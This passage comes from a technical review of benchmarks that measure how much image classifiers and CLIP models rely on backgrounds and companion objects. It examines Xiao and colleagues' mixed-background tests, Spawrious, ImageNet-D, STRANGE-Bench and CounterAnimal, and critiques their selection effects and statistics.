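| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from the next class in the list |

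Networks trained on background-only pictures named the missing object correctly about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy comes from the hole left by the object, which shows how big the object was. A network trained only on objects against black still got about 23% of the background-only pictures right. Xiao and colleagues avoided software that fills holes with plausible content, because it might fill a gap on a flower with an insect.

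These scores show how much a network can learn from backgrounds, but not how much an ordinary network uses them when the object is there. For that, the mixed versions are better. Here are the results for ResNet50, trained in two ways:

| Training data | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Only the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

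The ImageNet network loses 13.9 points when its object moves to another background of the right class (Mixed-Same), and 6.0 more when the background's class becomes random (Mixed-Rand). The other network loses 6.4 points and then 14.3, so it depends more on the background's class, even though the total drops from Original to Mixed-Rand are similar, at 20 and 21 points. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure reliance on background as the difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. This slightly understates the reliance, because one random background in nine comes from the right class by chance.

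Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the ImageNet networks had smaller gaps. Going from 9 classes to 144 finer ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and changing the amount of training data made no noticeable difference. But all 144 classes belonged to the nine groups. The 630 ImageNet classes outside those groups include lakesides and valleys, and a network trained to distinguish these as well may learn that grass or water alone doesn't determine the class. Xiao and colleagues mention data from other classes as a possible cause, but they don't test this.

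Two other figures from this study need more caution. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network name the background's class, but this is a worst case over many attempts. If each background independently had only a 1% chance of fooling the network, about 200 tries would be enough to reach 87.5%. The researchers also estimate that a standard network needs the background for about 35% of pictures, those it gets right in the original and wrong in the Mixed-Rand version. That comparison has no Mixed-Same control, so it counts errors caused by pasting as reliance on the background.

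Training on Mixed-Rand pictures raised accuracy on new Mixed-Rand pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the original pictures. The network had now been trained on pictures with cut edges, so these were no longer a difference between training and test. However, its accuracy on backgrounds alone was only 15%, which suggests that it had also stopped using most of the information in the backgrounds.

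Removing the background doesn't give a neutral baseline, because few photographs show an object surrounded by solid black. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three blank backgrounds as controls: black, white, and random noise whose detail fades at finer scales. A result that holds on all three is less likely to be an artifact of one particular background.

### Letting a generator draw the scene

A text-to-image generator can avoid the cut edges and mismatched light of pasted images because it draws the object and the scene together. But it draws a different object each time, such as a different dog, so the object is no longer fixed across scenes.

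*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) contains 152,064 images of bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis, generated with Stable Diffusion in six settings: beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow. The prompts also varied the dog's fur colour, its pose and the time of day. A second model captioned each image, and the researchers kept only the images whose captions contained key words such as "dog".

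Its training and test sets are arranged in two ways. In the hardest one-to-one version, 97% of the bulldogs in one part of the training set and 87% in another are in the jungle, and the rest are on a beach. Each of the other breeds also has its own usual location, with the rest of its images on the beach. In the test set, the breeds swap locations, so every corgi is in the jungle. A classifier that relied on the background would get every test image wrong.

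In the hardest many-to-many version, the training images show both bulldogs and dachshunds on beaches and in snow, and both labradors and corgis in mountains and deserts. The test images swap the two pairs' backgrounds. A classifier that relies on the background would therefore choose the wrong pair, but the background wouldn't favour either breed within it.

A ResNet18 with standard training scored 65.7% in the first of these tests and 47.0% in the second, where guessing gives 25%. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels according to how well a standard network performed, and they offer no theory of why some arrangements are harder than others.

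The keyword check confirms that the picture contains a dog, but not that the dog is the right breed. The generator also learned from web images, so it too associates certain dogs with certain places. If it tends to make any dog in the snow look more like a husky, its dachshunds in the snow will look less like dachshunds, and accuracy will fall even if the classifier ignores the background. Random fur colours make the breeds even harder to identify, since colour normally helps to tell them apart.

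*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adds a stronger filter. It uses a later version of Stable Diffusion to generate images of each of 113 objects in each of 468 places, from prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". It also varies texture and material, which change the object's appearance instead of its context, and these variations account for 1,071 of the 4,835 images in the final set.

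A large CLIP model correctly classified 95.8% of the generated pictures with varied backgrounds, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet and 66.9% of ObjectNet. Strange backgrounds, as generated, caused it very few errors. To make a hard test, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that this CLIP model, two others and a ResNet50 all misclassified. They kept at most 4.2% of the background pictures, and the large CLIP model necessarily scores zero on the ones they kept.

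ResNet101, which is closely related to one of the four models, scores 12.4% on the background pictures that remain, down from 67.7% on ImageNet. A smaller CLIP model scores 20.6%, down from 68.0%. Most of this drop comes from the filter. If the researchers had generated objects in ordinary places and filtered those pictures in the same way, accuracy on them would have fallen sharply too. The difference in accuracy between the two filtered sets would measure the effect of context much better.

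The accuracy of MiniGPT-4, a chat model that accepts images, fell only from 88.8% to 71.8%. Its task was easier, because it chose between just two names, the correct one and the wrong one that CLIP scored highest, so guessing would give 50%.

A filter of this kind also keeps images that the generator drew wrongly. In one example, CLIP labels a plunger on a badminton court a tennis racket. The court may have misled CLIP, or it may have led the generator to draw a plunger that looks like a racket. Zhang and colleagues had 679 paid workers check the pictures, which should have removed the worst cases. But a picture could also pass if the object could be used as the labeled one, even if it looked like something else.

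### How STRANGE-Bench makes its scenes

STRANGE-Bench, from Gairola and colleagues, controls the generated scenes more closely. Its contexts are mostly other objects, such as a microwave beside a zebra, and it ranks pairs by NPMI, calculated from 117,266 COCO training photographs. Each scene goes through five stages:

1. **Choosing objects.** A program picks a main object from COCO's 80 classes and up to five companions. Typical companions should have an NPMI of at least 0.1 with the main object and with each other. Atypical ones should have −0.1 or less, or never appear together in the training photographs.
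2. **Planning the picture.** A small language model decides where each object goes and writes a caption that describes the arrangement. For 21% of the scenes, a fixed set of rules does the arranging.
3. **Drawing and labelling.** Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws the caption up to three times, until SAM3, a program that outlines objects by name, finds everything on the list.
4. **Checking.** Grounding DINO, a detector that takes written names, rejects pictures with extra or duplicate objects. SAM3 and another detector then look for anything it missed.
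5. **Assembling the set.** The program drops incomplete scenes and trims the typical and atypical groups to equal size.

Of 12,375 planned scenes, 5,523 (44.6%) remained after filtering. The first check passed 85% of renders with a single object but only 47% of those with five companion objects, so the generator, the detector or both did worse on crowded scenes.

These checks bias the result in the opposite direction from ImageNet-D's filter. ImageNet-D keeps objects that models fail to recognise, while STRANGE-Bench drops any scene in which SAM3 can't find one of the objects. If unusual objects nearby make SAM3 miss things, the benchmark excludes the hardest scenes and the measured gap is too small. Grounding DINO has a further advantage because it is both a checker and one of the tested models. Its gap on the final scenes is only 2.4 points.

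The 17 sub-tiers vary the number of companion objects and how unusual they are. Twelve of them form six matched pairs, one typical and one atypical sub-tier for each number of companions from zero to five. With no companions, the pair differs only in whether the background is natural or unusual. Two more sub-tiers repeat the one-companion case with a small main object, and the last three pair objects that never appear together in COCO.

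The label "never" is approximate. Things like people and cars appear with almost everything, so 40 of the 466 scenes in the main "never" group contain no pair that fits the label. Only 36% of that group's pairs are also absent from Objects365, which has 1.7 million training photographs.

### The scores, and whether the drawings are at fault

Gairola and colleagues fine-tuned a DINOv3 network to list every COCO object in a picture. They scored it by F1, which falls when the network misses an object or lists one that isn't there. Co-DINO, a detector trained on COCO, also has to locate the objects and is scored by average precision.

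| Companions | DINOv3, typical | DINOv3, atypical | Co-DINO, typical | Co-DINO, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 79.2 | 90.5 | 87.0 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 87.3 | 79.0 |
| 3 | 88.3 | 54.0 | 86.9 | 78.4 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 48.0 | 85.5 | 77.3 |

An unusual background on its own made almost no difference to the DINOv3 network, but its score fell with every additional unexpected companion. A more likely explanation than crowding is that each unexpected companion counts as further evidence against the other objects, as sand counted against the cow. Four typical companions lowered the score by less than three points, so crowding can't be the main reason. The scoring also exaggerates the effect. An object counts as detected only if the network gives it a probability of at least 0.5, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 turns a correct answer into a miss.

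Gairola and colleagues ran three studies to test whether poor drawings were the cause. The participants didn't know which sub-tier a scene came from. The studies used an earlier version of the benchmark, with 4,003 scenes and looser checks.

In the first, people judged 330 scenes on realism, whether the main object was identifiable, whether the object boxes were correct, and whether anything was unlabelled. Pass rates for typical and atypical scenes with the same number of companions differed by 2.2 points on average. For identifying the main object, the difference was at most 1.1 points. Among the pictures that remained after the checks, the generator doesn't seem to have drawn unusual combinations much worse than usual ones. The scenes were still less convincing than photographs, with 87.1% of ratings positive on all four questions, compared with 95.5% for COCO.

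The second study was the listing test described earlier, in which unlikely accompanying objects barely affected people but made the network miss the main object far more often. In the third, five people rated how often 200 pairs of objects occur together in life, based only on the objects' names. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with NPMI, so pairs that are rare in COCO mostly seem rare to people too.

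These studies make it unlikely that the generator failed to draw the objects. They can't rule out small flaws, such as odd textures, that affect a network but not a person. They also can't detect moderate differences in how well an object is drawn, because people scored 97 or 98%, close to the maximum.

### The same comparison on photographs

Gairola and colleagues also sorted real photographs from COCO's validation set by which objects appear together, which avoids relying on an image generator. For each object, they took the 20% of its companions with the highest NPMI and the 20% with the lowest. A photograph is typical if it contains at least one companion from the first group and none from the second, and atypical if the reverse is true. Balancing left 465 typical and 389 atypical photographs, covering 64 of the 80 objects.

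| Model | Gap on photographs |
|---|---|
| Co-DINO with a ResNet50 | 9.5 points |
| Co-DINO with a larger network (Swin-L) | 5.4 points |
| Grounding DINO | 6.3 points |
| DINOv3, with only a new last layer trained | 8.6 points |
| CLIP | 9.5 points |
| OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP | 11.0 points |

They found a gap in all five families of models they tested. The fifth is LLaVA-OneVision, a chat model that accepts images. The families perform different tasks and are scored differently, so OpenCLIP's gap of 11.0 points and Co-DINO's gap of 5.4 are not directly comparable.

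These photographs have no generation artefacts, but their typical and atypical groups are less closely matched. In the generated scenes with companions, the median object size differed between the two groups by less than 1% of the picture's area. The photographs are matched only on the number of pictures per main object. A toaster photographed with a car may well be small or half hidden, which would lower a model's score even if the model did not rely on context. Coverage is also thin, as 28 of the 64 objects have fewer than three atypical photographs. Choosing the companions by their NPMI in Objects365 instead shrank the gaps by 0.5 to 3.9 points but did not eliminate any of them.

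More training data didn't reduce the gap in any of these comparisons. OpenCLIP was trained on about 2 billion captioned images and CLIP on 400 million, but OpenCLIP has the larger gap on photographs and on generated scenes (14.7 points against 10.8). Across three generations of DINO models, whose training sets grew from ImageNet to about 1.7 billion images, the gap on generated scenes rose from 19.3 to 21.5 and then 23.9 points. The generations also differ in how their developers selected the images and trained the models, so the amount of data may not explain the increase.

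Among models trained on the same data, larger ones did better. From the smallest model to the largest, the gap on generated scenes fell from 16.5 to 11.0 points for OpenCLIP and from 28.1 to 19.8 for DINOv3. The largest OpenCLIP model also divides images into patches 14 pixels wide, compared with 32 for the smallest, so some of its advantage may come from capturing the objects in more detail.

### Why training closed one gap but not the other

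Gairola and colleagues then tried to reduce the gap with a training method called Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, or AAS. It pastes extra objects into training pictures and favours those that rarely appear with the largest object already there. The probability of pasting object j into a picture whose largest object is a is

P(j | a) ∝ exp(3.5 × A), where A = (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2

A is 1 for pairs that never occur together and 0.4 for a typical companion with an NPMI of 0.2. The method therefore pastes a companion from a pair that never occurs together about eight times as often as the typical one (exp(3.5 × 0.6) ≈ 8).

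AAS builds on two existing methods that paste objects without regard to what is already in the picture. Simple Copy-Paste uses objects cut from real photographs, and XPaste also uses generated ones. AAS replaces them for the last part of training and adds 7,805 scenes produced by the benchmark's pipeline, none of them in the benchmark. The final model is the average of the resulting network and the one that XPaste or Simple Copy-Paste produces on its own.

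The largest effect was on the fine-tuned DINOv3 network. Compared with standard training, XPaste with AAS cut the gap by 23.0 points on generated scenes and by 1.6 on COCO photographs. The results for the other training methods help to explain the difference:

| Training method | Gap on generated scenes | Gap on COCO photographs | Gap on Objects365 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.2 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
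| InstanceAug (generated changes to objects, no new companions) | 21.8 | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| MixUp (blends two pictures) | 17.5 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| Simple Copy-Paste | 4.3 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| XPaste | −0.7 | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| XPaste with AAS | −0.8 | 3.9 | 7.7 |

XPaste alone removes 22.9 of the 23.0 points, so nearly all of the improvement comes from pasting in general. On photographs, adding AAS to XPaste makes a 0.2-point difference, which is about as large as the variation between repeated training runs. AAS adds more to Simple Copy-Paste, where it lowers the gap on generated scenes from 4.3 to 1.2 points, but the gap on COCO photographs rises from 3.7 to 4.0.

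The gap on photographs was only 5.5 points to begin with, so it could not have fallen by 23 points as the gap on generated scenes did. But the reduction was also proportionally smaller, since XPaste with AAS removed the whole gap on generated scenes and less than a third of the gap on photographs. For Co-DINO, the gap also fell more on generated scenes (from 6.3 to 1.0 points) than on photographs (from 9.2 to 8.8).

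The networks' familiarity with the generator's style is unlikely to explain the gains. InstanceAug adds generated material to training but leaves the gap almost unchanged, while Simple Copy-Paste removes most of it using only real objects. The networks also didn't just memorise particular objects from the extra scenes, because those scenes covered only 40 of the 80 classes and the gains were about as large on the 3,234 benchmark scenes made up entirely of other classes. Replacing COCO's NPMI scores with those from Objects365 during training changed the results by at most 0.3 points.

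Another possibility is that pasting prepares a network for collages, in which complete, unconnected objects share a sparse scene. The captions in STRANGE-Bench describe quite similar scenes. But practice with collages should help with typical generated scenes too. XPaste raised the DINOv3 network's average score on typical scenes from 89.7 to 93.8, closing 40% of the gap to a perfect score. On atypical scenes, it raised the score from 67.5 to 94.4, closing 83% of the gap. Familiarity with collages therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement, and weaker reliance on companion objects is the natural explanation for the rest.

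If so, most of the gap on photographs probably has another cause. MixUp and XPaste have almost the same gap on COCO photographs, 4.2 and 4.1 points, although their gaps on generated scenes differ by 18 points. We would expect a gap of about 4 points to remain if the atypical photographs simply show smaller or more hidden objects, because pasting does not make those objects visible. The Objects365 results are consistent with this, since XPaste with AAS lowered the gap by only 0.2 points on that test, which has about ten times as many photographs. But the network's F1 there is only about 40 on typical photographs and 32 on atypical ones, so other difficulties may hide an improvement.

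Here too, the measured gap depends on the choice of score. In a separate experiment to tune AAS, the DINOv3 network had a gap of 9.2 points on COCO photographs by mean average precision, which is based on how the network ranks the pictures and uses no fixed threshold. The remaining gap could therefore be more than twice as large as the gap measured by F1.

The data can't separate two explanations for the gap that remains on photographs. The typical and atypical photographs may differ in other ways, or pasting objects into the training pictures may reduce reliance on context only in collage-like scenes. Comparing typical and atypical photographs with objects of the same size and visibility would test the first explanation. Pasting the same number of objects into the training pictures, but choosing only typical companions, would test the second. If that closed the gap on generated scenes just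 as well, practice with collages would be the better explanation.

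## Benchmarks selected with a model's own errors

A benchmark builder can also use a model's errors to choose hard contexts. ImageNet-D selects individual images this way, and CounterAnimal applies a milder version to real photographs. Wang and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They grouped animal photographs by background and used one CLIP model's accuracy to choose an "easy" and a "hard" background for each animal. CLIP models lost more accuracy from the easy to the hard backgrounds than ImageNet models did, although CLIP had done better on earlier tests of distribution shift. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) includes CounterAnimal in its tests of methods that remove a bias from a model's internal representation.

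### How the photographs became two groups

Wang and colleagues built the dataset in four steps:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife photographs, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 pictures of each.
2. They removed pictures by hand if the label was wrong, pixels were damaged, several kinds of object were visible, or the animal was mostly hidden or filled less than half of the frame.
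3. They gave each remaining picture one of 14 background labels, such as water, snow, grass, sky or a person's hand, and dropped the pictures that were hard to label.
4. They ran a CLIP model on the pictures, with ImageNet's 1,000 class names as the possible answers. If its accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, they kept the animal. The background with the highest accuracy became its easy group and the one with the lowest became its hard group.

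The model used for selection was a ViT-B/32, a fairly small network trained on the 400 million images in LAION-400M. The dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animals. Polar bears are easy on snow (97.6% correct) and hard on grass (70.9%). Vultures are easy in the sky (87.8%) and hard in trees (41.8%).

"Hard" here means hard for one model, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the hard backgrounds are also rare in training data. They searched LAION-5B, a larger collection from the same source, for the 100 images that best matched an animal's name, and counted the backgrounds. Of the 44 animals with published counts, 36 appeared more often on the easy background, seven appeared more often on the hard one, and one tied. This supports the idea that the hard backgrounds are rarer, but many of the counts are tiny. For example, the search found one flamingo on water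 and none in the sky. Images that closely match a name are also likely to show the animal in a typical scene, so the counts may exaggerate how common those scenes are.

The Arctic fox and the ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, are two of the seven exceptions. Both are easy to classify on snow and hard on grass, although grass was slightly more common in the search results. Both animals are white in winter and brown or grey in summer, so the photographs on grass probably show animals of a different colour. The selecting model's accuracy on foxes fell from 67.5% on snow to 26.1% on grass, and the change in colour may explain much of the drop. Vultures present a similar problem because they spread their wings in the sky and fold them in a tree.

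For water snakes, context reliance is a more natural explanation. The selecting model recognised 68.9% of them on water and 1.2% on the ground, the largest gap in the dataset. The class name contains the word "water", so in a picture of a snake in a pond, both the snake and the pond match the caption "A photo of a water snake".

### CLIP models and ImageNet models

The selecting model's average gap over the 45 animals was 30.2 points. In the main comparison, the other CLIP models had gaps of 9 to 24 points and the ImageNet models had gaps of 8 to 20. Models with about the same accuracy on the easy photographs give a fairer comparison:

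| Model | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, a filtered web collection | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L, a newer design | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |

The ImageNet model has the smaller gap in both pairs, by 5.1 points in one but only 1.7 in the other. These figures weight all 45 animals equally. If every photograph is weighted equally instead, the gaps in the first pair are 16.0 points for CLIP and 15.4 for the ImageNet model. Weighting each animal equally is better, but the advantage almost disappears under another common way of averaging, so it is weak support for a general claim about two families of models.

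Wang and colleagues also conclude that larger CLIP models are more robust. Among models trained on LAION-2B, a set of about 2 billion captioned images, the accuracy gap between easy and hard photographs fell from 24.2 points for the ViT-B/32 to 10.6 for the largest network. But the largest network also made fewer errors on the easy photographs. Both models made about 1.9 times as many errors on hard photographs as on easy ones, so they were about equally robust by that ratio. Wang and colleagues report that larger models also had higher effective robustness.

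The chat models MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA were tested on an easier task, with only 20 possible names per animal, chosen because the selecting model confused them most. The paper's main table repeats the CLIP scores from the 1,000-name task, apparently by mistake. The correct scores, in an appendix, are slightly higher. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 86.4% on easy photographs and 72.1% on hard ones, a gap of 14.3 points.

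The chat models had smaller gaps than the CLIP model, 8.3 points for MiniGPT-4 and 10.0 for LLaVA, but they were also much less accurate on the easy photographs, at 48.0% and 40.1%. They were no more robust when the gap is measured as a share of accuracy on the easy photographs, since MiniGPT-4 lost 17% and LLaVA lost 25%, compared with 17% for the CLIP model.

Cutting the list of names from 1,000 to 20 raised the CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy on hard photographs by less than two points, so nearly all its wrong answers were among the 20 confusable names. Its gap fell from 15.1 to 2.9 points when Wang and colleagues accepted the right name anywhere in its top five answers. The model probably tends to confuse similar animals rather than name the scene, as ResNet50 sometimes did on FOCUS.

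### A theorem about CLIP's training

Wang and colleagues argue mathematically that training on captions doesn't prevent a model from relying on backgrounds. Their simplified setting has two classes and describes each picture by two numbers. One number represents the animal and averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second represents the background and averages +m or −m, with a sign that nearly always matches the animal's. The captions reflect the same two numbers. A simplified CLIP, with linear functions in place of neural networks, learns to match pictures with captions.

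The theorem needs four main assumptions:

- The training set is large, and the pictures and captions have at least a comparable number of dimensions.
- The share of training pictures with a matching background approaches 100% as the training set grows.
- The background's number varies less than the animal's.
- The background signal is strong enough that m ≥ 1 + σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the animal's number.

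Under these conditions, the model almost certainly classifies pictures with a matching background well and misclassifies at least about half of those with a mismatched one. For example, if σ is 1, the background's standard deviation is 0.5 and m is 2, the theorem's formulas give an accuracy of at least 97.7% on matching backgrounds and at most 34.5% on mismatched ones. A rule that used only the animal's number would be right 84% of the time on both.

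The theorem's second assumption, that the link between animal and background is nearly perfect, is strong. It doesn't fit the king snakes in the LAION search, which appeared 24 times on their easy background and 21 times on their hard one. The theorem also doesn't compare CLIP with ordinary training on labels, so it can't explain why ImageNet models had smaller gaps.

Wang and colleagues compared training with captions to training with labels in an experiment. They fine-tuned CLIP models both ways on pictures of nine kinds of object, where 80% of the pictures in each class had that class's own background colour. Training with captions gave no meaningful advantage in robustness, even when the captions named the background colour. The theorem and the experiment support the claim that CLIP's training method offers no special protection, but neither is evidence that it makes the problem worse.

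### How large a gap chance can produce

As with ObjectNet's rooms, choosing the best and worst of several backgrounds creates a gap even if the background has no effect. Suppose a model correctly classifies 70% of an animal's photographs whatever the background, and the builder compares six backgrounds with 150 photographs each. The standard error of each measured accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 150), or 3.74 percentage points. On average, the highest of the six accuracies exceeds the lowest by 2.53 standard errors, or 9.5 points. About 93% of animals like this would pass the 5% test.

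Wang and colleagues list 14 possible backgrounds but don't report how many they compared for each animal. Six groups of 150 would take 900 photographs, which is more than they downloaded for any animal, so the real groups must have been fewer or smaller. These changes have opposite effects:

| Backgrounds compared | Photographs in each | Average gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 4.2 points |
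| 4 | 150 | 7.7 points |
| 4 | 100 | 9.4 points |
| 6 | 150 | 9.5 points |

Chance can't explain most of the selecting model's 30.2-point gap. The gap was at least 10 points for each of the 45 animals and over 50 for four. The calculation is also close to a worst case. If backgrounds really differ a lot in difficulty, the one with the highest measured accuracy is usually the easiest, and selection adds less to the gap.

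Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their selection procedure also overfitted the original wording of the captions. When they repeated the test with a standard OpenAI method that averages 80 phrasings of each caption, the selecting model's gap fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points. The gap also fell by 3.4 to 5.5 points for the other three networks of the same size, so part of the improvement probably comes from better captions in general.

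ImageNet models don't use captions, so a selection that exploits badly worded captions puts only CLIP at a disadvantage. With the 80 phrasings, the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 falls to 12.5 points, and its difference from the matched ImageNet ViT-B/16 falls from 5.1 points to 2.5.

### Why results on other models don't remove the problem

Wang and colleagues' main defence is that other CLIP models, which were not used in the selection, also had large gaps. This is good evidence against pure chance, because the other models would have an average gap of about zero if the backgrounds made no difference and each model's errors were independent.

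But models tend to fail on the same pictures. If several photographs of lizards on rock happen to be blurred, rock may become the hard background, and other models will do badly on it too. If two equally accurate models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each background, the second model shows half of the chance gap, or about 4.7 of the 9.5 points. At a correlation of 0.3, it shows about 2.8 points.

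This can bias the comparison between families. CLIP models probably share more errors with the CLIP model used for selection than ImageNet models do. Given the correlations above, the ImageNet models would have a two-point advantage unrelated to context. Testing on new iNaturalist photographs of the same animals on the same backgrounds would remove the effect of chance.

New photographs would still show systematic differences, such as the fox's summer coat or a vulture's folded wings. These differences make the animal harder to recognise in any sample, so they lower other models' scores too.

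For a few animals, the selection did not carry over to other models. The selecting model was 17.5 points less accurate on beavers on grass than on beavers in water, but a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data was 9.3 points more accurate on grass. Wang and colleagues concede that the selection may have overfitted to the selecting model in such cases.

### When an ImageNet model does the selecting

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ImageNet ResNet50 as the selecting model. They call the result CounterAnimal-I. The comparison between the two families reversed:

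| Model | Gap when a CLIP model selected | Gap when an ImageNet model selected |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M | 30.2 points | 19.7 points |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 15.1 points | 14.1 points |
| ImageNet ResNet50 | 15.4 points | 27.7 points |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 points | 18.4 points |

Wang and colleagues take this as support for their method. They think LAION and ImageNet contain different misleading links between animals and backgrounds, so models trained on each dataset need a test that targets that dataset's links. They describe CounterAnimal as deliberately biased towards CLIP and argue that tests built around ImageNet models made CLIP look too robust.

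That criticism of the earlier tests is reasonable, but it applies equally to CounterAnimal. On either set, the family that includes the selecting model looks worse. Averaged over the two sets, the gap is 14.6 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 14.2 for the ImageNet ViT-B/16. These averages are only a rough guide, because the models' easy accuracies aren't as well matched on the second set (81.7% and 85.1%), but they give little reason to think that one model relies on context more than the other.

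The reversal doesn't prove that the two families learned different links, because chance selection could also produce it. Each selecting model's gap was 10 to 12 points larger on its own set than on the other, not much more than the 9.5 points in the calculation. But the ImageNet ViT-B/16's gap also grew by 8.4 points, even though it wasn't the selecting model. For chance to explain that, it would have to share nearly all of ResNet50's chance errors, so some of the difference between families is probably real.

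Wang and colleagues list the backgrounds in both sets for nine animals. Eight have the same easy background in both, and six or seven have a different hard one, depending on which of the paper's two hard backgrounds for the bulbul, a songbird, is used. We would expect this if the two selecting models had learned similar links between animals and backgrounds, and the ranking of the less helpful backgrounds was noisy. A benchmark builder could avoid the problem by selecting and measuring on separate halves of the photographs, or by choosing backgrounds from counts in the training data instead of a model's errors.

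### Removing the background

If the hard photographs are hard only because of their backgrounds, the gap should disappear when the backgrounds do. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this with a method called OCCAM:

1. A segmentation model, HQES, outlines everything in the photograph, including the animal and parts of the scene.
2. For each outline, the program paints everything outside it grey, crops the picture to a square around what remains and enlarges the square to full size.
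3. The program chooses one of these cut-outs as the animal, and CLIP classifies it.

Rubinstein and colleagues usually chose the cut-out for which CLIP gave the correct label the highest probability. This isn't possible in practice, where the label is unknown, but they used it to separate the effect of removing the background from the difficulty of finding the animal. They also tried a method that doesn't use the label, choosing the cut-out for which five CLIP models' predictions had the highest confidence.

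| Model and method | Gap with the full photograph | Cut-out chosen by the label | Cut-out chosen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, grey background and crop | 15.0 points | 8.5 points | 8.8 points |
| AlphaCLIP ViT-L/14, animal marked | 17.0 points | 15.2 points | 16.4 points |

The paper concludes that the hard photographs would still be about 8 to 10 points harder without their backgrounds. For two other CLIP models, trained on the filtered collections DataComp and DFN, removing the background barely changed gaps of about 10 and 6 points.

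The AlphaCLIP result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole photograph, along with an extra input that marks the area to focus on. Rubinstein and colleagues' results on Waterbirds suggest that the background still affects it. Marking the bird raised AlphaCLIP's worst-group accuracy to 89.1%, while CLIP reached 96.0% when the background was grey. The gap's fall from 17.0 to 15.2 points therefore shows that marking the animal helps little, but it doesn't show how much of the gap would remain without a background.

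Using the true label to choose a cut-out could also distort the result. A photograph may yield many cut-outs, and picking the one that most favours the right answer gives CLIP several chances to correct a mistake. The hard group has more mistakes to correct, so this alone could narrow the gap. The program might also pick a patch of water because it suggests "water snake". On Waterbirds, however, Rubinstein and colleagues found that only 5 of 100 chosen cut-outs didn't show the bird, and using true outlines raised worst-group accuracy only from 96.0% to 96.7%. Choosing without labels gave almost the same gap on CounterAnimal, 8.8 points, so the use of labels doesn't seem to matter much here.

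Cropping is a more serious concern, as it was with Borji's crops of ObjectNet. If the animals in the hard photographs are smaller, some of the 6.5 points that disappeared may be due to their size. The experiment lacks a control that crops the photographs to the same squares but leaves the background in place. The difference between those crops and the grey ones would be a better estimate of the background's effect.

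Other errors could work in the opposite direction. A bird among branches is harder to outline than one in the sky, so the hard cut-outs may omit more of the animal or include more of the scene. The result depends heavily on the outlines, since those from a different model, FT-Dinosaur, left a gap of 12.7 points instead of 8.5. Better outlines than those from HQES might close more of the gap. But they would not remove differences in the animals themselves, such as an Arctic fox's coat, and these may account for much of the gap that remains.

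### Finding the background's share of the errors

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, left the images unchanged and asked which regions led CLIP to its wrong answers. Their method groups an image's patches by similarity, so sky might form one group and feathers another. It then blocks CLIP from using one group at a time and measures how much the match between the image and a caption falls. A heat map shows the groups with the largest effect.

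For each error, a heat map for the wrong answer was compared with an outline of the foreground from another program, GroundedSAM. If the map overlapped mainly with the background, the error was classed as "background-driven". If it overlapped with the foreground, GPT-4o was given the right and wrong names and asked whether the two categories look alike. If it answered yes, the error was classed as "fine-grained".

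A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues put background-driven errors at 6.23% for the easy set and 7.26% for the hard set, and fine-grained errors at 60.4% overall. They therefore argue that the background explains little of the difference in error rates between the two sets.

The paper doesn't state what these are percentages of, but they must be shares of the errors, since 60.4% of all photographs would exceed the total error rate in both sets. Background-driven errors therefore affect about 2.0% of the easy photographs (6.23% of 32.1%) and 3.4% of the hard ones. This makes them about 70% more frequent in the hard set, although the paper's percentages for the two sets are nearly equal. The 1.4-point rise is still only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap between the sets.

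It does depend on whether a heat map can identify an error caused by context. Suppose a photograph shows a water snake on the ground, and CLIP's match with each caption is the sum of a part from the snake and a part from the ground:

| Caption | From the snake | From the ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water snake" | 0.205 | 0.010 | 0.215 |
| "Garter snake" | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.220 |

CLIP answers "garter snake", and the snake's body supplies 91% of that caption's score, so the heat map highlights the body. GPT-4o would presumably rate the two names as similar, so the error would count as fine-grained. But without the ground, CLIP would have given the right answer. The ground determines which of two similar snakes CLIP picks, even though it contributes little to either score. This may be a common kind of error in CounterAnimal, where most mistakes seem to be between similar animals.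 A map of the difference between the wrong and right captions' scores would be a better test.

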